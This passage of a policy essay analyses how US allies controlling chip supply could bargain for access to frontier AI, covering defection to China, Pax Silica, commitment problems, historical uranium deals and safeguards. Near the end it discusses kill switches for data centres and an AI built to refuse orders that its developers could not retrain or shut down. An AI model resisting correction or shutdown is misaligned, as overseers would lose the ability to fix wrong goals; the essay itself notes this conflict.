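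The United States could not switch off a model the allies owned, which is the advantage of building one over pooling chokepoints. But the allies would still have to buy American chips for it, and at first they would need American coding agents to work at a competitive speed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says it is unrealistic to expect the United States to allow this for long. A government that considered Fable 5 too dangerous to export would not want to supply the hardware for a foreign equivalent.

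Leicht's plan therefore needs chokepoints too. If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would restrict lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and thinks it has a better chance than earlier attempts to use ASML, because the demand, that chip sales continue, is modest. Nvidia would have strong reason to lobby Washington for the coalition, since it wants to sell the chips and a shortage of parts would hurt it badly. This is probably the most realistic part of the plan, given how much the fate of the MATCH Act seems to have depended on Nvidia's influence.

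The same reasoning could help a coalition that wanted only access to American models. AI companies also want to sell abroad, and a demand that Anthropic and OpenAI would support in Washington is much more likely to succeed than one they would oppose.

*The Future's Not Set* points out that both plans could fail because members leave, and concludes that the allies should try the cheaper one first. If it failed, they could use the same organisation to build a model. But Leicht's plan would use up the coalition's chokepoints to protect its chip supply, so the allies could not also trade them for access. They would also have to stay united for at least four years rather than for one negotiation. Leicht suggests committing most of the money, staff and data centres in a way that a departing member could not undo, which is a much larger version of the deposit in the earlier example.

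Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper compromise, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier that would keep the sellers of better models from charging too much. Leicht objects that such a model would be of little use in the situation the allies fear most, in which the United States keeps the best systems for itself and they really are much better. This is a fair objection to relying on the model, but a weaker one to having it as a fallback during negotiations, like South Korea's national models.

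Leicht does not expect the $500 billion project to happen. The most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they depend too much on American protection. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would still have ASML, but it would have no high-bandwidth memory and much less of the world's chipmaking equipment. Its threat to retaliate would then rest largely on ASML, whose monopoly did not worry American officials in 2022.

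## Whether a host could defect to the leader's rival

A host that can't win a dispute with the United States by withholding chips could still offer them to China. *Defection* means moving supply or allegiance from the AI leader to its rival. No government in Tokyo, Seoul or Taipei has proposed defecting. But a good enough offer from China could improve a host's terms with Washington even if the host never accepted the offer, as long as Washington believed the host might.

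### Policies short of changing sides

Most governments that want good relations with both powers are doing something much milder than defecting. Kazakhstan is *hedging* by joining both the American and the Chinese AI groupings, so it will still have a partner if one of them lets it down. Malaysia is trying to stay *neutral*, though this will not be easy, according to a November column in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

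*Selling to both sides* is a commercial policy followed by companies in US-allied countries, such as ASML and SK Hynix. It does more harm in a shortage, when a chip sold to a Chinese customer is one that an American customer can't have. In *full defection*, the host would send its scarcest products to China instead of the United States and would probably lose American military protection.

### Davidson's argument for keeping China as an alternative

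Tom Davidson defends a threat of full defection in the plan for middle powers that he wrote for Forethought. His argument has five steps:

1. A country without frontier AI will not be able to protect itself.
2. The United States may refuse to share its best models.
3. China is the only other source of frontier AI.
4. The United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China.
5. An ally that is credibly ready to supply China instead can therefore get access to American models.

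Davidson would much prefer the allies to help the United States and receive access as a reward. He also wants them to host data centres and buy shares in AI companies, which would make them harder to cut off. He thinks they should turn to China only if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security. He concedes that threatening to sell chips to China is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable, but thinks this may change as governments realise how powerful AI is becoming.

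The table tests his premises for the three Asian hosts. It leaves out the fourth, since the United States clearly needs all three.

| Premise | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs frontier AI for its security | So far mainly to protect banks and other networks | For the same reason, and because North Korea might obtain Chinese AI | More than the others, because its likely attacker has models close to the frontier |
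| The United States may refuse | It did in June 2026 | It did in June 2026, after suspicions about a Korean telecom operator | The June order covered all foreigners |
| China is the only other source | True of the very best models | True of the very best models | True, but China is also the threat |
| It could credibly supply China instead | Only in part, by relaxing controls on equipment | More easily than the others, but still at great risk | No |

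### Whether the hosts need what China could offer

The first premise depends on how fast AI improves. Davidson has in mind *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and an army without it might be helpless against one that had it. If progress is slower, an army using last year's model would be at a disadvantage in some areas, especially cyber operations, but it would still have its missiles and ships.

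China's models are good enough to make China a serious alternative to the US for most purposes. In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that a cheap Chinese model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI in cost and capability. Alibaba's AI became the most downloaded in the world, according to Fortune's *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026). The gap between US and Chinese models is probably wider in cybersecurity.

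A host doesn't have to defect to use China's open-weight models. South Korea could run one on its own computers while sending all its best memory chips to Nvidia. China would then have little extra to offer in return for chips. It could offer early use of unreleased models, or models adapted for the host's armed forces, but giving a Chinese company access to its military networks would be a security risk for the host.

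China's best models may not stay available abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because American models such as Mythos had alarmed them. If Beijing kept its best models at home, hosts would lose a free fallback, and China would gain something it could trade for chips. Beijing would also have shown that it can cut off foreign users for the same reasons as Washington, so a host that changed sides to avoid being cut off by the United States would face the same risk from China.

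China also makes too few AI chips to serve large foreign customers, so a host's supply would be very valuable to it. An extra shipment of memory might help a developer that is short of hardware more than one that already has plenty. Selling to China would hurt the United States more than simply stopping exports, because it would also strengthen a rival, and Washington would respond more harshly for the same reason.

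### Whether a host could credibly leave

A host would have to trust China a lot to accept its offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host's deal with the United States is worth 35. China's offer is worth 60 if China keeps it and minus 20 if China breaks it, because the host would by then have lost American protection. Switching makes sense only if the chance that China will keep its word is above about 69 per cent. If the United States cuts off AI access and the value of its deal falls to 15, a chance of about 44 per cent is enough. The threat to defect is therefore most believable after the United States has cut off access, which is too late for the host to use it to prevent the cutoff.

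For Taiwan, a broken promise could mean the end of self-government. If that outcome counts as minus 200, Taiwan would need to be 83 per cent sure that China would keep its word before siding with it, even after an American refusal. It has good reason to be less sure. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after the handover in 1997, but in 2020 Beijing imposed a security law under which the authorities have jailed much of the opposition. China says the law is consistent with its promise, but few Taiwanese voters agree. In June 2025 Taiwan instead put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its own export-control list.

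Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government in Japan seems very unlikely to move its factories' output to China in return for AI. Both countries claim the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. In November 2025 Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, and China told its citizens not to travel to Japan. Japan could more plausibly relax its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, which some of its companies never wanted. That would please many customers and annoy Washington but leave the alliance intact.

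South Korea comes closest to having a real choice. China doesn't claim its mainland, buys a large share of its exports and has big Korean memory-chip plants on its soil. But China is North Korea's treaty ally, and it has punished South Korea before. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to accept an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets run by Lotte, which had provided land for the system. If American troops left, South Korea would face a nuclear-armed North Korea with only China to restrain it.

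Dependence on American technology also makes defection harder for all three. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea, under the foreign direct product rule. A host that defied such rules could lose the American machines, software and spare parts its plants need, and China could not replace most of them. The host's factories would produce less for China than they had for the United States, and their output would fall further as the machines wore out. China might still want the host's engineers, though it is also training its own so that it won't need foreign chips.

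The fifth premise also works against the second. To make a threat of defection believable, a host would have to prepare for it, with talks in Beijing, Chinese supply contracts and perhaps Chinese models in government offices. American officials would probably treat those preparations as a reason to refuse access, as they reportedly did with SK Telecom's suspected links to China. A host may gain a little bargaining power by quietly keeping good relations with China, as long as it doesn't advertise that it is ready to change sides.

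### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to make defection less attractive through Pax Silica, its group of supply-chain partners. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists the governments that signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025.

| Date | Step | Governments involved | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore, United Kingdom | Shared aims, with no penalties |
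| 25 June 2026 | New signatures | Ten more countries, and the European Commission for the EU | The same |
| August 2026 | Draft American letter | 35 signatories of a separate statement on AI | To stay out of China's rival framework or face exclusion |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom | To coordinate through five working groups |

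The June entries come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, and European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about two pages long and contains no duty that a court or another member could enforce. Its signatories "recognize", "encourage" and "seek". The declaration criticises dumping and overcapacity without naming China. It includes frontier models among the technologies on which members should work together. The most important provision for hosts is that members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

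Japan and South Korea signed that sentence exactly six months before the order of 12 June cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models. The order broke no promise, because a government can endeavour to provide access and still decide against it. After the order, Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, asked that trusted partners take part in such decisions rather than have controls imposed on them, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

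The State Department took a harder line in the August letter. After China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, the department drafted a warning to countries considering both groups. Pax Silica members would get access to shared investment opportunities, but those that also joined the Chinese framework would lose their place. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said, according to Outlook Business' *China or US*. Reuters, which obtained the undated draft, could not establish when the department would send it.

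At the time, about two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica, The Jerusalem Post reports, and Kazakhstan was the only one known to have joined both groups. Japan and South Korea would therefore have lost nothing from the threat unless they later wanted to hedge. The threat was also about joining a Chinese organisation, which is much more public than downloading a Chinese model.

If Washington demands loyalty, hosts may become less willing to commit to it. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica good and overdue, but points out that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States. He doubts that they should rely on President Trump's policies, which may not last. A host would make a poor bargain if it permanently gave up the option of working with China in return for a policy that the next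 president can drop.

The San Francisco Declaration added working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry it out. In March, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but public records don't show how much of this Congress has approved or the department has spent. Even the full amount would be less than 1 per cent of the cost of one large chip project. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by a Chinese state newspaper, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle".

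Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose chokepoints are the hardest to replace, did not sign the declaration in San Francisco. Neither absence suggests a move towards China, since the ten governments met at a retreat for founders, the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, and none of the ten recognises Taiwan as a state. But the declaration does not cover the two suppliers whose defection would hurt the United States most. American export law and, for Taiwan, fear of China keep them on the American side.

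### SK Hynix in Dalian and New York

Companies have their own reasons to avoid choosing a side. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's memory plant in the Chinese city of Dalian for $9 billion, and took control shortly before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The plant makes NAND flash, memory that keeps data when the power is off, for SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm.

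In 2026 SK Hynix offered Washington something close to a bargain. Solidigm would build two plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and might eventually invest $100 billion. In return, SK Hynix wanted licences to ship American equipment to Dalian, where higher output would help pay for the American plants. According to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, the company argued that it would only be filling an empty cleanroom. Its yearly licences allow some equipment for the existing lines, but none for raising capacity or upgrading technology.

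The American government was divided. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials seemed excited about the investment when they met Solidigm's executives in August. Nearly ten meetings followed, but in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, still did not want more American tools to go to China for expansion. The Treasury, which would have had to waive a separate restriction on investment, was waiting for Commerce to decide.

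On 4 December, with the licences still not granted, two people familiar with the matter said Solidigm had dropped the New York plan (The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026). The New York governor's office confirmed this and blamed the Trump administration. One of the two people said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. Prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027.

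The United States thus gave up a very large factory rather than let an ally's company expand in China, which is discouraging for any host that hopes to trade investment for more freedom to sell to both sides. But flash memory gave SK Hynix little leverage because it will soon be plentiful, and Washington might have been more flexible if the company had linked the licences to high-bandwidth memory.

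SK Hynix would do badly if Seoul moved fully to either side. It would lose Nvidia's orders and its American equipment if Seoul defected, and could be left with an ageing plant in China if Seoul sided completely with Washington. China's Global Times has tried to exploit this by urging Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, thinks Beijing has an obvious interest in dividing the allies, but that there are grounds for its complaint that Washington neglects the companies' commercial interests.

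### Toshiba and Ishihara

A Japanese case from the 1980s gives some idea of how the United States reacts when an ally supplies its rival. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, shipped the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controllers. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries and Japan restricted exports to communist states, and the sellers hid it with false export papers.

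When the affair became public in 1987, American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. The navy had begun quieting them before the machines arrived, so the machines' exact contribution is uncertain. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan stopped Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and increased the penalties in its export law.

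The punishment that became law in 1988 was milder. It barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, but it barred Toshiba itself only from selling to the American government, with exceptions. American companies that used Toshiba's parts had lobbied hard against a general ban. Dependence on a host's products can therefore soften American retaliation without preventing it. Toshiba Machine had acted secretly and against Japanese law, and Washington would surely have reacted more strongly if Japan's government had approved the sale.

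Shintaro Ishihara, a politician in Japan's governing party, suggested such a policy two years later. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), a book he wrote with Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, he claimed that American nuclear missiles depended on Japanese chips for their accuracy. He argued that Japan would upset the military balance if it sold its chips to the Soviet Union and stopped selling them to the United States. This is an earlier form of Davidson's threat, although Ishihara wanted respect for Japan rather than access to a technology.

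Japan's government never adopted the idea, so the threat was never tested. An unauthorised translation caused anger in Washington, and Morita kept his essays out of the official English edition. The basis for the threat soon disappeared. The Soviet Union, the alternative customer, collapsed in 1991. Japanese companies had about half of the world chip market in the late 1980s and have only around a tenth today, mostly for reasons unrelated to Ishihara, such as competition from South Korea and a strong yen. American policy also contributed to this decline. A 1986 trade agreement set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, which made it easier for Samsung to compete, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest maker of DRAM.

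## Whether a promised share would be honoured

An AI leader in a hurry might offer a host a generous deal, such as a permanent share of what AI produces, even without being threatened. But the host would deliver its chips within a few years, while most of the gains would come later, when the leader might no longer need the host. The leader could then pay much less than it had promised, and no court could make it pay the rest.

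### Why an honest promise can fail

A *commitment problem* arises when two sides cannot make a deal they both want because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses this to explain why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise moderation, since that might prevent the war, but no authority above the two states can enforce the promise. As *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains, both states know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. In Fearon's words, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect an attack.

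This could happen even if neither side were greedy or dishonest. American officials might sincerely intend to share the gains from AI with South Korea, but their successors would negotiate with a South Korea they no longer needed. To preserve its bargaining power, South Korea could withhold memory chips while the United States still needed them. It would not go to war over this, but withholding chips would also destroy some of the joint gain.

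The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar reversal in foreign investment in 1971 and called it the *obsolescing bargain*. A government offers a foreign company tax cuts and subsidies to open a mine. Once the company has invested in a mine it can't move, the government can raise taxes or add conditions. Governments then ask "What have you done for me lately?", a phrase that *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) takes from Vernon's last book. TSMC could find itself in this position in Arizona because it can't move its finished plants, though it can still bargain over those it has not yet built.

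A host can also lose bargaining power by building specialised plants. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed price of $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay off and $1,500 to run, so the printer breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can find an excuse to cut its payment to just above that, and the printer will keep printing at a loss. If there were no second publisher, the price could fall to about $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 a day the press would earn if the printer moved it elsewhere.

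Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, measures the risk of a holdup by how much more a plant is worth to its main customer than to anyone else. By this measure, South Korea's memory plants are fairly safe because they can switch to ordinary memory, but Taiwan's packaging lines for AI processors are more exposed because they have few customers outside the United States.

Companies protect themselves against hold-up by merging, signing long contracts, or relying on the other side's wish for future business. An ally can't merge with the United States. Courts can enforce a supply contract between SK Hynix and Nvidia, but not an American promise to defend South Korea. Allies therefore rely mostly on the United States wanting future business with them, and that wish is weakest when the United States expects to become self-sufficient.

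### A two-period example

In a simple model, a leader and a host bargain twice, once early in the buildout and once after AI has made the leader much richer. Both times they follow Nash's rule, so each gets the value of its fallback plus half of the surplus.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leader's fallback | 20 | 900 |
| Host's fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus | 80 | 100 |
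| Leader gets | 60 | 950 |
| Host gets | 40 | 50 |
| Host's share of the joint gain | 40% | 5% |

If the leader had promised the host a permanent 40 per cent, it would owe 400 in the second period, but it would have to pay only 50 if it broke the promise and bargained again.

The host still gets slightly more than before, so it may not mind if it cares only about its own living standards. But the leader's income has risen from 1.5 times the host's to 19 times. A host that worries about its security has good reason to mind, because the leader could turn that income into military power.

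The leader could try to pay the missing 350 in advance. It would then owe the host 40 + 350 = 390 in the first period, when the two sides together produce only 100. A leader with good credit could borrow the difference, and over both periods it would end up with 660, the same as if it had kept its promise. But its voters would have to accept a loss of 290 now for gains that might never come.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a side growing stronger can credibly offer. It can hand over all of the present gain. It can also promise the part of the later gain that it could not get without the other side. The limit is

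G₁ + δ(G₂ − a₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the joint gains in the two periods, a₂ is the leader's later fallback, and δ is the value now of one unit of later gain. If both sides value the two periods equally, δ is 1 and the limit is 100 + (1,000 − 900) = 200. Nobody should believe a larger promise, because the leader would do better by walking away in the second period.

A host with no better choice will accept 40 now and 50 later. The deal breaks down only if the host can get more than 200 by holding out. If withholding chips in the first period could keep the leader's later fallback down to 200 without reducing the later joint gain, the host would get nothing at first and 400 afterwards. The leader could not credibly match that, so the host would hold out, even though the two sides would then produce 1,020 in total instead of 1,100.

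That case seems unlikely for chips, because withholding them would probably reduce the later gain as well. It might also make the leader self-sufficient sooner, as Japan's 2019 export controls led South Korea to make its own hydrogen fluoride, and it would invite retaliation.

A more likely loss is that the host builds too little. If the host had to spend 60 on new plants to be useful in the second period, it would get back only 50, so it would not build them. The leader would then get 900 instead of 950. If the leader paid 20 of the cost in advance, the host would profit by 10 and the leader would get 930. A leader that wants its hosts to expand therefore has a selfish reason to pay something early, though far less than 390.

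### What uranium bought Britain and Belgium

The United States made such promises to Britain and Belgium during the Second World War. Its atomic bomb project used British scientists and uranium from the Belgian Congo, and both allies expected to share in the technology afterwards.

Britain got its terms in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent, according to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later memorandum by the State Department's atomic adviser, Arneson, records a broader promise from September 1944. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full military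 and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it.

Very few people knew about this promise. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy and asked the British for a photocopy, according to a note in the State Department's published records.

In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a new memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. American negotiators also worried about helping to build them in a country so exposed to attack. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law in August 1946, severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they voted for the Act.

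Uranium then gave Britain some leverage. Under a temporary arrangement from July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Arneson reports that Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have most of the ore. Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but the Americans shared less than it wanted. The new arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb.

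Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958. By then Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington. Congress changed the law to allow exchanges with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. Bargaining over uranium had gained Britain limited information after about two years, but developing its own bomb did much more to restore the cooperation Roosevelt had promised.

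Belgium made its bargain with the United States and Britain in September 1944. Its foreign minister enclosed the text in a letter, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944). Belgium would deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide and give the two countries first refusal on all Congolese uranium until ten years after the contract ended. In return, they would pay for the ore and, if they decided to use it for commercial energy, let Belgium take part "on equitable terms".

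Belgium had to supply a definite quantity of ore, while the American and British obligation depended on a decision that the two governments could put off. Belgium also needed their agreement before it could itself use the ore for energy. According to a State Department record, American officials thought in 1947 that they should tell the Belgians that Belgium would share in industrial atomic energy, but later than it expected.

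The delay was hard to defend in Brussels because the agreement was secret. In *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1947), the American ambassador forwarded a Belgian memorandum that mentions frequent questions in parliament about the uranium. Senator Libois complained that Belgium was "literally giving away her riches", according to Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science*.

By 1951 Belgium wanted money and technical help for a four-year atomic programme. According to the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, Belgium also argued that any settlement had to take account of the Congo's interests, or critics would call it economic imperialism. The Congolese had no part in the talks.

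In 1955 Britain agreed to give Belgium nuclear information and materials for peaceful uses, on terms as good as those for any other large uranium supplier outside the Commonwealth. The treaty (FCDO, 1955) recognises the value of the Congo's ore and excludes weapons. Belgium signed a civil nuclear agreement with the United States the same year, after waiting 11 years. By then the United States was offering civil nuclear help to many countries that had supplied no uranium.

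Belgium lost control of the mines when the Congo became independent in 1960, but it kept what it had learned. In 1962 it started up Western Europe's first pressurised-water reactor, using American technology. A host that receives know-how while its product is still important can keep the benefit after that importance fades.

The atomic case may make waiting look safer than it would be in an AI race. Britain had 12 years to build its own weapons after the Atomic Energy Act. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 4,000-fold in that time, so an ally that started late might never get close enough for the leader to want a new agreement.

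### Data centres, shares and staged delivery

Fearon notes that a rising state can escape the commitment problem by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by allowing rivals to take territory to match their own gains. Several proposals for AI follow this idea, though *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) still treats a durable guarantee of access as an open question.

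The two-period example provides a way to compare these safeguards. Without a safeguard, the host later gets 50. A safeguard raises this by half the sum of what the leader would lose and what the host would gain if the deal broke down. That sum would have to be 700 for the host to get the promised 400.

| Safeguard | What it would take to reach 400 | The leader's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on host soil | Centres worth 350 of the leader's 900, if the host could run them as well as the leader | The host could seize them or steal the model |
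| Shares in AI companies | A claim on about 39 per cent of the 900 | Foreign ownership of strategic companies |
| Staged delivery | Not possible with this safeguard alone | The host could stop after receiving payment |
| Allied power to disable data centres | The power to shut down 700 of the 900 | Blackmail, accidents and stolen keys |
| AI that refuses to subjugate allies | Not possible, though it protects the 50 | Loss of control over its own AI |

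Data centres on host soil give the host country more bargaining power, because the AI company can't move them once they are built. Raymond Vernon called this kind of shift the obsolescing bargain. In his Forethought plan, Davidson wants allies to build secure data centres with AI companies in return for guaranteed access. He thinks the companies would gain too, because capacity abroad would strengthen them in disputes with their own government.

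If the developer could lock the model remotely, the host would gain much less than the leader lost, because it would be left with processors that could run an open model but would wear out within a few years. The leader would also keep most of its capacity at home. If only a tenth of the leader's 900 depended on centres in the host country, the host's later payment would rise from 50 to at most 140.

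American officials could reasonably object that a host might seize the data centres over an unrelated quarrel or fail to protect them from spies. Davidson also wants allies to use as much AI as possible, so that cutting them off would cost AI companies more. But heavy use also makes the allies more dependent on AI, and if both sides would lose the same amount from a cutoff, the split doesn't change.

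The leader can't pay 390 out of a gain of 100, but it can give the host shares today as a claim on the later gain. If the host owned 39 per cent of whatever the leader could earn alone, it would have about 350 without any further deal, and half of the surplus would bring it to 400. This works only if the host receives the shares as payment for chips, because the price of shares bought on the market would already include the expected boom.

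Owning shares in American AI companies is also different from owning a share of the American gain from AI. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of that gain will go to the companies' customers, and a large stake in Anthropic or OpenAI could be worth far less than 350. Shareholders have no right to use a company's model either, as Samsung and SK Hynix, which own part of Anthropic, found in June 2026.

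The leader could take back much of the value by taxing foreign shareholders heavily or forcing them to sell. It might object to large foreign stakes from the start, because shareholders can learn secrets and vote on company policy. The United States already reviews foreign investments for security risks and can block them or limit the investors' votes.

Under *staged delivery*, each side hands over a little at a time and can stop if the other cheats. South Korea could tie each year's priority supply of memory to progress on submarine fuel. Powell describes a related 1996 model by Fearon in which two states bargain repeatedly over land that brings military strength, so every concession weakens the state that makes it. They still never fight, as long as each concession changes the balance of power only a little.

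That result favours peace, but the weaker side keeps giving up land because each concession is no worse than fighting. Staged delivery would similarly stop the leader from taking a large shipment and giving nothing in return, but it would not keep the host's share at 40 per cent, because the leader would negotiate each new stage with a better fallback.

The model also fails if a single concession suddenly makes the recipient much stronger, as handing over a mountain pass might. A shipment of chips that allowed an intelligence explosion to begin would have this effect. A host that recognised such a shipment would want full payment before sending it, but it might not know which shipment mattered. The leader plans data centres years ahead and would dislike a supply that could stop at every stage.

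### Switches and AI that refuses orders

Davidson's more drastic proposal is to give allies kill switches for American data centres. If the United States withdrew access to its AI after developing superintelligence, the allies could destroy the data centres. He credits the AI Futures Project with the idea and expects governments to consider it only once they fully grasp what is at stake.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a less violent version. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. The designers could set the threshold so that any two-thirds of the countries could stop the data centres but no single country could.

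In the example, a switch that disabled 700 of the leader's 900 would secure the full 400 promised to the host. A switch that disabled all 900 would give the host 500, more than it was promised, so the leader would have reason to refuse it. The leader could also fear that allies would use the switch in a trade dispute or that China would steal the keys. Requiring a minimum number of keys to operate the switch reduces the risk of misuse in a trade dispute but does less to prevent a clever attack on the system.

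The allies would have to worry about whether the switch still worked. The United States could build data centres without one, or use its best AI to find a way around it. The allies might also hesitate to use the switch, because they would lose the AI services their own hospitals and armies depended on, and the United States would still have its conventional weapons.

Davidson's final safeguard is an AI that would refuse to help the leader attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Such an AI would not preserve the host's share, since the leader could still grow much faster, but it could stop the leader from using threats to take more. Without such an AI, if the leader could threaten to reduce the host's later fallback from zero to minus 200, under Nash's rule the host would pay the leader 50 instead of receiving 50.

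The optimistic argument is that the United States would give up very little. It could still become as rich as it liked, and it has no great wish to conquer Japan or Britain. In return its allies would have less reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

The promise binds only if the United States can't undo it. Davidson points out that Americans would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy the computers it ran on. In effect, they would have permanently handed military and political power to a machine. That would also conflict with the basic safety precaution of keeping the ability to correct an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. Davidson himself says the plan might seem insane to the United States.

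Allies would find it just as hard to check the promise. They could inspect how the developer trained the model, but they would also need to know that no group of people and other AIs could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He therefore expects any such arrangement to develop gradually, and wants allies to start with smaller demands, such as published rules for the AI used by the American government and military AI that obeys international law. He also mentions training the AI to guarantee allies equal access, which would protect a larger share but require the United States to give up even more control.

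### MacAskill's shared project

If the leader can't make a believable promise about its own AI, the allies could ask to own the AI jointly with it. William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill tentatively considers the plan desirable and says many of its details are surely wrong.

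The proposed AI project would be modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build the models, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project.

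| Owner | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Votes would follow equity, but only countries could vote. The United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters most to hosts, because the four chip-supplying founders could block a decision together even though they held only a few per cent of the equity.

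The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves that condition out and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count excluded their non-voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to take even major decisions alone. A host that joined on the draft's terms would lose its main protection because of a drafting gap.

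The plan also includes physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, every founder's leader would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Nobody could decrypt the weights without two-thirds of the founders. Encryption would protect stored copies better than working ones, since a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it.

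The project offers hosts less money than the original promise in the example. If it captured the whole later gain of 1,000, the eight smaller founders would share 150, and they would have to pay 15 per cent of the investment to get it. Their votes and data centres might be worth more than the dividends.

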